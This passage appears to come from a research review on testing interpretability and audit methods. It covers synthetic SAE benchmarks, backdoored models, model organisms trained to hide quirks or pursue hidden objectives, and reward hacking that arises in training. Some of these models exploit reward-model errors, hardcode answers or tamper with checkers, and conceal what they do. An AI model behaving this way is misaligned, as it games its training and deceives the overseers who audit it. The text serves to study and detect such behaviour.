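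The synthetic features also differ from a trained network's in how they are arranged. Their directions are placed without regard to which features are active together, whereas a trained network can reduce interference by letting two features overlap only if they rarely occur at the same time. Lindner and colleagues saw this in their compressed "x" network, where the variables that shared dimensions included the position markers, only one of which is active at a time. An SAE that performs poorly on random overlaps might do better on overlaps like these.

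InterpBench has the same weakness if its small gradients are a side effect of strict training. A method that relies on gradients could then fail on InterpBench but work on an ordinary network, so the test would not be a worst case or a lower bound for that method.

The argument is more convincing when the failure persists as incidental settings change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the frequency and strength of the features, and the depth of the trees. Matryoshka SAEs generally still matched the features best, and Matching Pursuit SAEs still rebuilt the activations best. However, a simple older design matched the feature directions best when feature strengths varied widely. Together with their poor scores on language models, these results are a good reason to doubt Matching Pursuit SAEs. A single low score on the standard settings would be a reason to look for the cause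 before dropping a method that might still work.

### Judging real metrics by synthetic models

Most SAE research still relies on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs trained on language models. A language model's true features are unknown, so each test measures something a good SAE should be able to do. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of these metrics by rerunning them with new random seeds, tracking them over the course of SAE training, and, where possible, comparing them with the SAEs' true quality on SynthSAEBench.

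The best metric was sae-probes, which tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text. It uses 113 data sets, compared with 5 for an older version, sparse probing. Its score varied by about 0.2% between seeds. On the synthetic model, sparse probing had a rank correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with how well an SAE's latents matched the true directions, for features the SAE could be expected to learn.

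Two metrics failed. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are switched off. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one profession leaves the others unaffected. When many latents were switched off, both scores fell as training continued, as if training made an SAE worse. On the synthetic model, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. At its standard setting, TPP had about zero correlation with true quality.

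The metrics that passed can still miss flaws in an SAE. Chanin took an SAE for Gemma 2 and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent pointed in the wrong direction. Its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, because that metric uses only the encoder. An SAE with random weights still scored 0.745. The metrics also ranked similar SAEs inconsistently. The average rank correlation between metrics was only 0.08 across four variants of one design, compared with 0.44 across four SAEs chosen to be very different.

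Using SynthSAEBench to check these metrics is partly circular. One argument for its realism is that it ranks some SAE designs the same way SAEBench does. Chanin then uses SynthSAEBench to decide which SAEBench metrics to trust. If those metrics are misleading, agreement with them is poor evidence that the synthetic model is realistic.

The verdicts also depend on how the synthetic features are generated. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strength varies, the correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 for SCR and from 0.00 to 1.00 for sparse probing. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between quality and the number of active latents on that version. That may be right, but each changed version was tested with only five trained SAEs, too few to support a firm conclusion about either metric. Two other metrics could not be checked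 because they need real text or a real language model, and the synthetic features have no verbal meaning.

SCR and TPP scores also fell during training on Gemma 2, so the case against them does not depend on the synthetic model. The case for sparse probing is weaker, because a metric can be repeatable and rise during training while measuring the wrong thing. The only direct evidence that sparse probing measures the right thing comes from the synthetic model. Chanin accepts that even the metrics that passed may be wrong on language models.

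### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

An untrained network provides a different kind of ground truth. Nobody knows its features, but it has certainly learned nothing, so a metric meant to detect learned concepts should give it a low score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

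They scored the latents with *automated interpretability*. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what activates it. It then uses the description to judge which words in other passages activate the latent, and the score is the ROC-AUC of these judgements. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations were also often similar.

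As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, and the score fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks' scores depended on each word entering the network as the same vector every time. Random layers change that vector without erasing the word's identity, so a latent can respond to a single word. The description "active on the word *bank*" is then easy to write and accurate, even though the random network has learned nothing about banks.

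The latents support this explanation. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

It is less clear why SAEs can rebuild random networks' activations so well. If an input vector is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by random weights gives a sum of the same features along new directions, so a random network may preserve structure that was already in the language. The network may also create structure of its own. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks made even unstructured inputs easier to rebuild from a few latents, but they leave open which effect matters more.

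Random and trained networks do not always give similar results. Scores for random networks were lower in the smaller Pythia models, and earlier work had found clear differences between trained and random networks with one layer. SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because many ideas in language are tied to a rare symbol in the input, unlike useful chess ideas such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

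Because SAEs can score similarly on trained and random networks, a high score alone cannot show that an SAE has found something the network learned, though it may have. An ROC-AUC of 0.8, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing whether the random copy got 0.5 or 0.79. The copy should also keep the size of the trained weights. Heap and colleagues found that copies made this way resembled the trained model more than the network's actual starting point did, which makes them a more demanding comparison.

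### Looking for a planted backdoor with an SAE

TrojAI's evaluators needed a similar control when they tried to find a backdoor with SAEs. Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluators trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on each layer of two question-answering models. One model was clean, and the other had a backdoor that made it answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in its input. Many latents seemed meaningful, responding for example to words about quantity or music.

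If one of the latents represented the backdoor, it should activate when the trigger appeared, even at unrelated words. The evaluators therefore looked at neutral words such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh" in passages with and without the trigger. They divided the number of latents active in both kinds of passage by the number active in either. This overlap should be lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one.

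The overlap was lower in several layers for passages containing the backdoor's trigger, "playfully". But it was also lower for passages containing "talkative", a false trigger that was about as common and had no special effect on either model. The backdoor therefore could not have caused the difference. Without the false trigger, the evaluators might have reported that the SAE had found the backdoor.

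The experiment covers only one backdoored model, and its ground truth is weaker than SynthSAEBench's. The evaluators knew that the model had a backdoor, but not whether the model represented it as a single direction, so either the SAE missed the feature or there was no such feature. TrojAI's linear probes detected active backdoors, but in different models. Running both methods on the same models would help distinguish the two explanations. If a probe found a direction that indicated the backdoor and no latent matched it, the SAE probably missed the feature.

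## Testing audit methods on language models trained to misbehave

Auditing a language model is a broader task than recovering known features, because the auditor must find out whether the model has an unwanted behaviour or objective without knowing in advance what to look for. Researchers test audit methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a particular behaviour, called a *quirk*. Many quirks are harmless, such as a preference for Italian food, because the test is only whether the auditor can discover them.

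A model organism is more realistic than the small networks in InterpBench because it starts out as an ordinary language model. But its quirk is artificial and usually comes from brief special training, which may make the quirk easier or harder to find than a fault that developed in normal training.

### How to train in a quirk

Suppose a researcher wants a model that favours Italian dishes whenever someone asks about food. There are four common ways to make one:

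- Transcript training uses conversations in which an assistant recommends Italian food. The model learns to produce the assistant's replies.
- Synthetic document training uses news articles, adverts and reports, written by another language model, that describe or hint at the quirk. The model learns from them as it would from web pages, and then tends to behave as they describe.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same question, one with the quirk and one without. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.
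- Distillation starts with a "teacher" that already has the quirk. The researcher collects its replies to many prompts and trains a clean "student" model on them.

In most model organisms, this training comes after the model's normal training, and nearly all the data is about the quirk. Researchers call this *narrow fine-tuning*. Real faults are more likely to come from a weak influence spread through a huge and varied training set.

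### An auditing game with one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find such an objective. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores replies roughly as people would. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it.

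The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also began to exploit the other five, and new errors described in its prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of exploiting reward model errors and not just 47 separate habits, so the researchers had good grounds for treating that objective as the correct answer in the audit.

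Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. On one team, a researcher using an SAE found it in 90 minutes. Another team with SAEs took 31 researcher-hours, and the third, which had agreed not to use SAEs, took 10. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and failed to find the objective after more than 70 researcher-hours.

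The game showed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence about which methods work best, since the teams differed in size and experience. All three successful teams also finished by finding the synthetic documents, which made up 1 in 10,000 of the texts in one of their data sets. As Marks and colleagues point out, these documents may have made the game too easy for anyone with the data. No document would describe an objective that developed from many small influences.

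The synthetic documents also contained an accidental clue, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing certain names for fictional people, such as Carlos Mendoza. The team without SAEs noticed that name in one part of the data, searched for it in another, and found a synthetic document. The team was about to search for more relevant terms anyway, so the clue probably did not change the outcome.

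### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves traces

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a clue inside the model as well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models with the originals on text that had nothing to do with the quirk:

1. They ran both models on 10,000 passages, mostly taken from the web, and recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage.
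2. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all passages.
3. They translated this average difference into words, using the model's own vocabulary.
4. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, which is called *steering*.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its average difference translated into words such as "culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista, the steered model gave a method for baking a cake.

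Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been trained on. With up to five questions to the models, it identified the general topic for 91% of them. An agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces probably arise because every training example shares a topic. If all the examples are about cakes, the model can predict them better by representing "cakes" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the fine-tuned model's shift along the direction of the average difference:

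h″ = h′ + P(h − h′)

Here h is the original model's activation vector, h′ is the fine-tuned model's, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference. For example, if the average difference lies along the first of two coordinates, h is (1, 3) and h′ is (5, 2), then h″ is (1, 2). With this change, all three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse at this, but so much of it had changed in fine-tuning that almost any replacement would have disrupted it.

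Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no such traces. A method that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on narrowly fine-tuned models but find nothing in a model whose fault came from broad training. TrojAI's language-model detectors had a similar problem when the evaluators stopped using fixed responses.

One possible remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. When half of the data was unrelated, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the models, especially one version of Llama, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the agent failed. To test whether the mixing itself hides the topic, researchers need to compare models that show the quirk equally often.

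### Matching how often the quirk appears

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 model organisms to find out how much the recipe matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three quirks:

- The model believes eight false facts about cakes, such as that they should bake at 450°F.
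- It favours Italian dishes when the subject is food.
- It brings up submarines when the subject is the military.

Six of the seven training methods were narrow fine-tuning on transcripts, on synthetic documents or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, *integrated DPO*, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of its original training with the quirk in less than 2.5% of about 378,000 preference pairs.

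The researchers then measured each model's *quirk expression rate*, the share of relevant prompts for which its reply showed the quirk. For the Italian food quirk, they asked each model 435 questions about food, and another language model judged the replies. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the models' rates for each quirk were similar.

A quirk that appears more often is likely to be easier to find. Suppose an audit method finds a quirk in a model trained on documents but not in one trained on transcripts. If the first model shows the quirk in 80% of relevant replies and the second in 20%, the method may have succeeded only because the quirk appeared more often, not because of how the documents affected the model's activations. Matching the rates largely rules out this explanation.

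Training methods can need very different amounts of data to make models express a quirk equally often. Among the OLMo models with the Italian food quirk, integrated DPO used all 378,000 preference pairs, about 1.2% of which contained the quirk, while training on documents alone needed 224 documents. Using the same amount of data for each method would have meant comparing strong quirks with weak ones.

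The rates did not match exactly, but nearly all were within six percentage points of the rate for integrated DPO. That difference is small for the submarine quirk, which appeared in about 77% of replies, but large for the Italian food quirk. Rates for the Italian food quirk ranged from 9.2% to 14.5% among the OLMo models, so one model showed it more than one and a half times as often as another.

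Szablewski and colleagues also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in reply to unrelated prompts, and that a language model could not guess the quirks just by reading the replies. The submarine models trained on documents failed the second check, so they left these models out of the main results.

### How the recipe changed the audit results

The study tested four main white-box techniques. All of them used the difference between the activations of the model organism and those of its *ancestor*, the model before quirk training:

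- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words.
- *Steering* follows the method of Minder and colleagues.
- The *logit lens* translates activations from inside the network into words by applying the network's last step early.
- The *Jacobian lens* does the same, but corrects for the way representations change between layers.

For the first two techniques, a language model that did not know the quirk had to guess it from the output. The lenses were scored by the total probability of words that a judge considered relevant to the quirk. These scores therefore measure whether the evidence was present, but not whether an auditor would have recognised it.

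The ranking of training methods by how easy their quirks were to find mostly did not carry over from one quirk to another, and it often changed with the base model. The OLMo and Gemma rankings were similar for the Italian food quirk but differed substantially for the cake quirk. A researcher who tested one quirk on one base model could therefore reach a conclusion about transcripts and documents that would not hold for another model.

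Random variation in training does not seem to explain these differences. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and most scores barely changed. However, the cake quirk was hard to detect with every technique, so its scores had less room to vary. Scores for the other two quirks might have varied more.

The source of the training data also mattered. For the submarine quirk, the team trained one set of models on rewritten versions of existing conversations and another on entirely machine-written ones. Both sets were trained with the same methods and showed the quirk at the same rates, but the second was generally harder to interpret.

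Integrated DPO gave the most consistent result. For activation oracles and steering, it produced the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every quirk on both base models. This is probably because the quirk was a small part of a large and varied data set, as it might be in a real model. The logit lens gave an exception with the Italian food quirk.

Distillation had an even larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models, each on replies from a teacher model built on the other base model, and matched their expression rates too. The table shows how often activation oracles led to the correct quirk.

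| Model organisms | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that narrow fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace in the model. A student model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may learn the quirk without the style.

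Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilled students as cheap and difficult test cases, but difficult test cases aren't necessarily realistic. Integrated DPO is arguably more realistic, because it resembles a way a model might really acquire a quirk. A low score on a distilled student shows that a method depends on some trace that distillation removes, but real faults may or may not leave that trace.

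When expression rates were equal, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the success of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons on OLMo models, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues instead found a clear decline, but they kept the amount of quirk data fixed and let the strength of the quirk vary, so a weaker quirk may explain part of their result. The studies also used different unrelated data. About 36% of the chat data that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in were duplicates, so the data were less varied than they had intended.

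Activation oracles and the logit lens generally did worse when they could not compare a model with its ancestor. The effect of the training method also changed. For Italian food, activation oracles scored about the same across all the training methods without the ancestor, but very differently with it. An outside auditor may not have the ancestor model, so results that rely on one could be far too optimistic.

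These results come from models with about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues say the models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, such as deception. A larger model might represent a strategy quite differently from a taste for Italian food, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems. The finding more likely to hold elsewhere is that a training recipe can change an audit's result without changing how often the quirk appears. One clear counterexample is enough to show that models that behave the same way are not always equally hard to audit.

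### Damage that an equal expression rate can hide

Two models can show a quirk equally often and still differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* re-examines the Lottery models and describes two cake models with the same quirk rate. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other kept repeating itself.

Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original model. Its score correlated with the models' general knowledge (0.76) and the quality of their ordinary chat (0.61). The sample includes three quirks, and differences between them may explain some of these correlations.

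A second set of models provides a better comparison. They follow hidden rules to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. The study retrained 80 of them with DPO and the same rules, which restored much of their general ability. Results from the logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability improved most.

Damage from training can therefore make a method look worse than it would on an undamaged model, while traces of narrow fine-tuning can make it look better, and both can occur in the same model.

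*How to train your model organism* recommends measuring knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of a model's reasoning and activations, along with the quirk. It also proposes a simple repair, which is to take a weighted average of the original weights W₀ and the fine-tuned weights W₁:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

The model keeps the full quirk and all the damage at q = 1 and is the original model at q = 0, so the researcher looks for a value in between that keeps enough of the quirk. The study tested this on models with three planted biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. Averaging preserved more of the models' general abilities, and an AI investigator's success at finding the biases again varied with the measures of model health.

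### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 larger models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used much larger models to test whether a tool helps someone complete an audit, which expression rates and activation scores do not show. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to show 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers.

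The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with transcripts and with synthetic documents. Asking the resulting models about the behaviour was often enough to reveal it, which would have made the test too easy, so the team also trained the models not to disclose it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of secrecy training gave 56 models.

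The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one of the 13 configurations it could only chat with the model, and in each of the others it also had one additional tool, such as an SAE or activation oracle. The agent investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

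With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write many document openings, which the target model continued as plain text. It worked best on models trained on synthetic documents, with success rates of up to 86.6%, probably because such models tend to write more text like their training documents. It helped much less on models trained on transcripts.

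The success of white-box tools also depended on the training recipe. The table compares the average success rate of the five tools with that of chat alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Secrecy training | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Weaker | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Change of less than 1 point |
| Synthetic documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
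| Transcripts | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

A benchmark made only of models like those in the first row would have shown that white-box tools help auditors. For the models in the last row, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent worse. This may be partly because the team tuned the tools on models with the weaker secrecy training, so the models with the stronger training were different from those used for tuning as well as harder to audit.

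The team did not match the strength of the behaviours across recipes, so it is unclear how much of the difference between document-trained and transcript-trained models comes from how easy the behaviour was to notice. The agent did somewhat better on document-trained models even without tools. Unequal strength is less of a problem for the white-box results, which compare success with and without a tool on the same models, but a stronger behaviour might still make a tool more helpful.

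An agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool finds, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In a model that hardcoded answers, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some tools also distracted agents. For example, agents that read one tool's summaries of earlier test conversations spent much of their time on ideas from those summaries instead of exploring for themselves.

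In other cases, the evidence helped. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. A low score for the whole system may therefore mean that the tool found nothing, or that the agent did not use its output well. A tester has to score the tool's output separately to tell which, as Sheshadri and colleagues did while developing their tools.

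### Misalignment that arises in training

A more realistic test case would be a model that developed unwanted behaviour without being directly trained to. Such behaviour could come from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. For example, a model that is supposed to write working code might interfere with the program that checks the code.

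In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the rewards in the company's real training environments also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. The models had learned about possible hacks from synthetic documents or their prompts, but nobody had trained them to misbehave elsewhere.

Other researchers could not study these models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They argue that a good model organism should have a plausible training story, meaning that a dangerous model might really arise in roughly the same way. The model organism's internal representations are then also more likely to resemble those of a dangerous model.

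Four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters were trained on programming problems whose checks had three known weaknesses. Most learned to exploit the weaknesses when the prompt described them. When only synthetic documents described the weaknesses, both Olmo models learned to exploit them, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Broader misalignment was much less consistent. For the Olmo models trained on documents, the average rate across several tests was 5.7% to 12.8%, and much of that came from one test, "Frame Colleague". One model misbehaved in 65% of replies on this test, but in no more than 5.5% on any of the other three that the study reports. A second training run with a different random seed gave 39% on the same test.

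Golechha and colleagues found that the original automatic judges had marked nonsense, confusion and even academic discussion as misaligned, so they replaced them with a stricter judge. The ground truth here depends on a judge's labels, unlike with a planted quirk, so an audit method could score lower for disagreeing with a mistaken label.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) left out the synthetic documents and used more varied programming environments. Its two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discovered hacks on their own and also cheated more often in some new environments. But they showed almost no broader misalignment. Kimi sometimes failed one test after training, but it had sometimes failed that test before training too.

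These models can become broadly misaligned under other conditions, since they did when fine-tuned directly on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may lead a model to associate reward hacking with a malicious character, though their training may also have been too short or used the wrong settings. Golechha and colleagues found some evidence that the documents contribute to misalignment. In two of their four models, training on documents raised the misalignment score before the model had any chance to hack, which did not happen in the Anthropic study.

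These experiments are only partly natural. The broad misalignment arose without direct training, but the researchers had supplied information about the hacks in many of the runs that showed it. The misalignment is also too unreliable to serve as ground truth for a large test of audit methods.

The reward hacking itself is a more promising target because developers already want to find it, it arises in a plausible way, and researchers can confirm it from what the model did. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same problems with the weaknesses removed. A tester could give an auditor one model of each kind without labels and ask which had learned to hack. A method that relied only on traces of training on programming problems would fail, because both models would have them.

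### The case for model organisms

Many of the researchers who found these problems still support using model organisms. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about them, provided designers make them harder and more realistic. Marks and colleagues compare auditing games to capture-the-flag contests, in which security specialists practise breaking into systems. These contests can be useful practice without closely matching a real attack.

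If researchers waited for real cases with a known answer, they would be trying audit methods for the first time on models that might be dangerous. The auditing game showed that access to the training data can help auditors a great deal. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but the result is still useful to anyone deciding what access to give an outside auditor.

A method's failure on a model organism can also be informative, as long as training has not damaged the model. If a method cannot find a quirk that narrow fine-tuning has made unusually visible, it seems unlikely to find a subtle one.

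The doubts mostly concern tests that use a single training method. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that nobody knows which training method produces models most like future ones, so tool developers should test on models trained in many ways. Szablewski and colleagues add that a result on one model doesn't mean much. There would be much stronger evidence that a white-box method works on real models if it worked on quirks from documents, transcripts, integrated training and distillation, and on several base models. None of the white-box methods in their two studies came close to working this broadly.

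## Judging results from generated environments and scenarios

A test case can also be a situation, such as a game level, a simulated room or a made-up conversation, in which researchers watch what an AI system does. Researchers can generate thousands of these with little effort. But because the same procedure produces them all, they may share a feature that nobody thought to vary.

### New levels from the same family

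In *procedural generation*, a program with adjustable settings creates each new game level, using random numbers to place the walls, enemies and rewards. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that work this way. Agents learn to play them by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn reward.

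Procgen was a response to older game benchmarks, in which an agent could do well by memorising the levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

They also gave agents the same sequence of levels every time, as the older benchmarks did. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Testing the agents on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

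Procgen is a good test of whether an agent can handle unseen levels of a game it has trained on, because the training and test levels differ only by chance. For the same reason, it cannot reveal a weakness that depends on a feature shared by every level of the game.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, has such a common feature. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left, a coin at the far right, and obstacles in between. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

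Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels until it reliably reached the coin. When they then put the coin in a random place in each level, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned exactly the same reward in training.

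*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) supports this explanation, reporting that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

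The 100,000 training levels varied the layout, the obstacles and the graphics, but the coin was always at the end. A million more levels from the same generator would not have exposed the problem, and neither would a held-out test set, because the coin would be at the end there too. TrojAI's hidden test sets had the same limitation.

### How much variation is enough?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent went after it much more often. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, read the chart as showing that goal failures fell to about a third. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

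But 2% is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes three maze games in which a mouse could learn a wrong goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually was. When training levels were sampled at random, the mouse learned the right goal in one game when about 1% of the levels distinguished the two goals. The other two games needed about 10%.

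Adding a small share of varied levels to training can fail to correct an agent because those levels hardly affect its average score. Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2% of CoinRun levels and at the end of the rest. An agent that always runs to the end might collect every coin in the other 98% and, by accident, 55% of the moved ones. Its average is 98% + 2% × 55%, or 99.1%, so training does little to change its behavior. A tester who used the same mix of levels would also see 99.1% and might conclude that the agent works. The failure is obvious only when the levels with moved coins are scored separately.

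Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so they assume it can end with any agent whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within some margin of the best. If the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than that margin, training may end with an agent that pursues only the wrong goal.

They also tried training methods that search for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so the search picks those levels more often. In the corner game, all the search methods worked when the cheese had moved in only 1% of levels. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one method did worse than random sampling because its estimates of the best possible score were inaccurate.

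A tester could use a similar search to find rare failures, but only in levels that the generator or the search's own edits can produce. One method prevented the failure when its edits could move the cheese, even though the cheese never moved in the original training levels. Testers would therefore benefit from listing the features a generator holds constant and changing them one at a time. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests measuring the fraction of these features that cause an agent to pursue the wrong goal when changed.

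### Comparing simulated and real robots

CoinRun has no real counterpart, so it cannot show how well a generated environment predicts performance in the real world. Robotics researchers can measure this directly by running the same control program in a simulator and on a robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory with three arrangements of obstacles and built a copy of each in the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine navigation models on the same routes in both places, for 810 runs in total. The *sim-versus-real correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores.

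With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. A score that also accounted for route length had a correlation of 0.603, but ranking the models by their simulated scores still put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

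Much of the problem came from one error in the simulated physics. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Some models had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. One model that used only a colour camera scored 0.80 on a combined measure of success and route length in simulation with sliding, 0.64 in simulation without it, and 0.61 on the real robot.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on or off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the score that included route length. The number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

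Adding a feature that sounds realistic can make a simulator less useful for predicting real results. Real robots make movement errors, but Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of these errors may not have matched the real ones.

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine models and room they used to measure the correlations. With 22 combinations of settings to choose from, one could easily do well by chance. The sliding error has a clear physical explanation, so removing it should help elsewhere too, but testing new models in a different room would be fairer.

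Later studies also found that the correlation between simulated and real results depends on the simulator and the task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing models for robots. The models' real scores had a correlation of −0.475 with their scores on a general simulated benchmark, and 0.895 with their scores in a simulation designed to match the real tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials from another project. The correlations for opening and closing things were positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

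*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm, using five control programs that follow written instructions. It ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones on nine tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and real results.

| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
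|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as lighting | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout of the objects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Objects to handle | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the programs perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking was useless when the appearance changed. Someone worried about poor lighting would therefore learn little from its average. The individual figures are rough, because a random ordering of five programs would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

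The study also checked which changes hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects were the biggest problem, followed by new layouts. REALM showed the same pattern, but in VLA-Arena new layouts were the biggest problem. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might have prioritized the wrong weakness.

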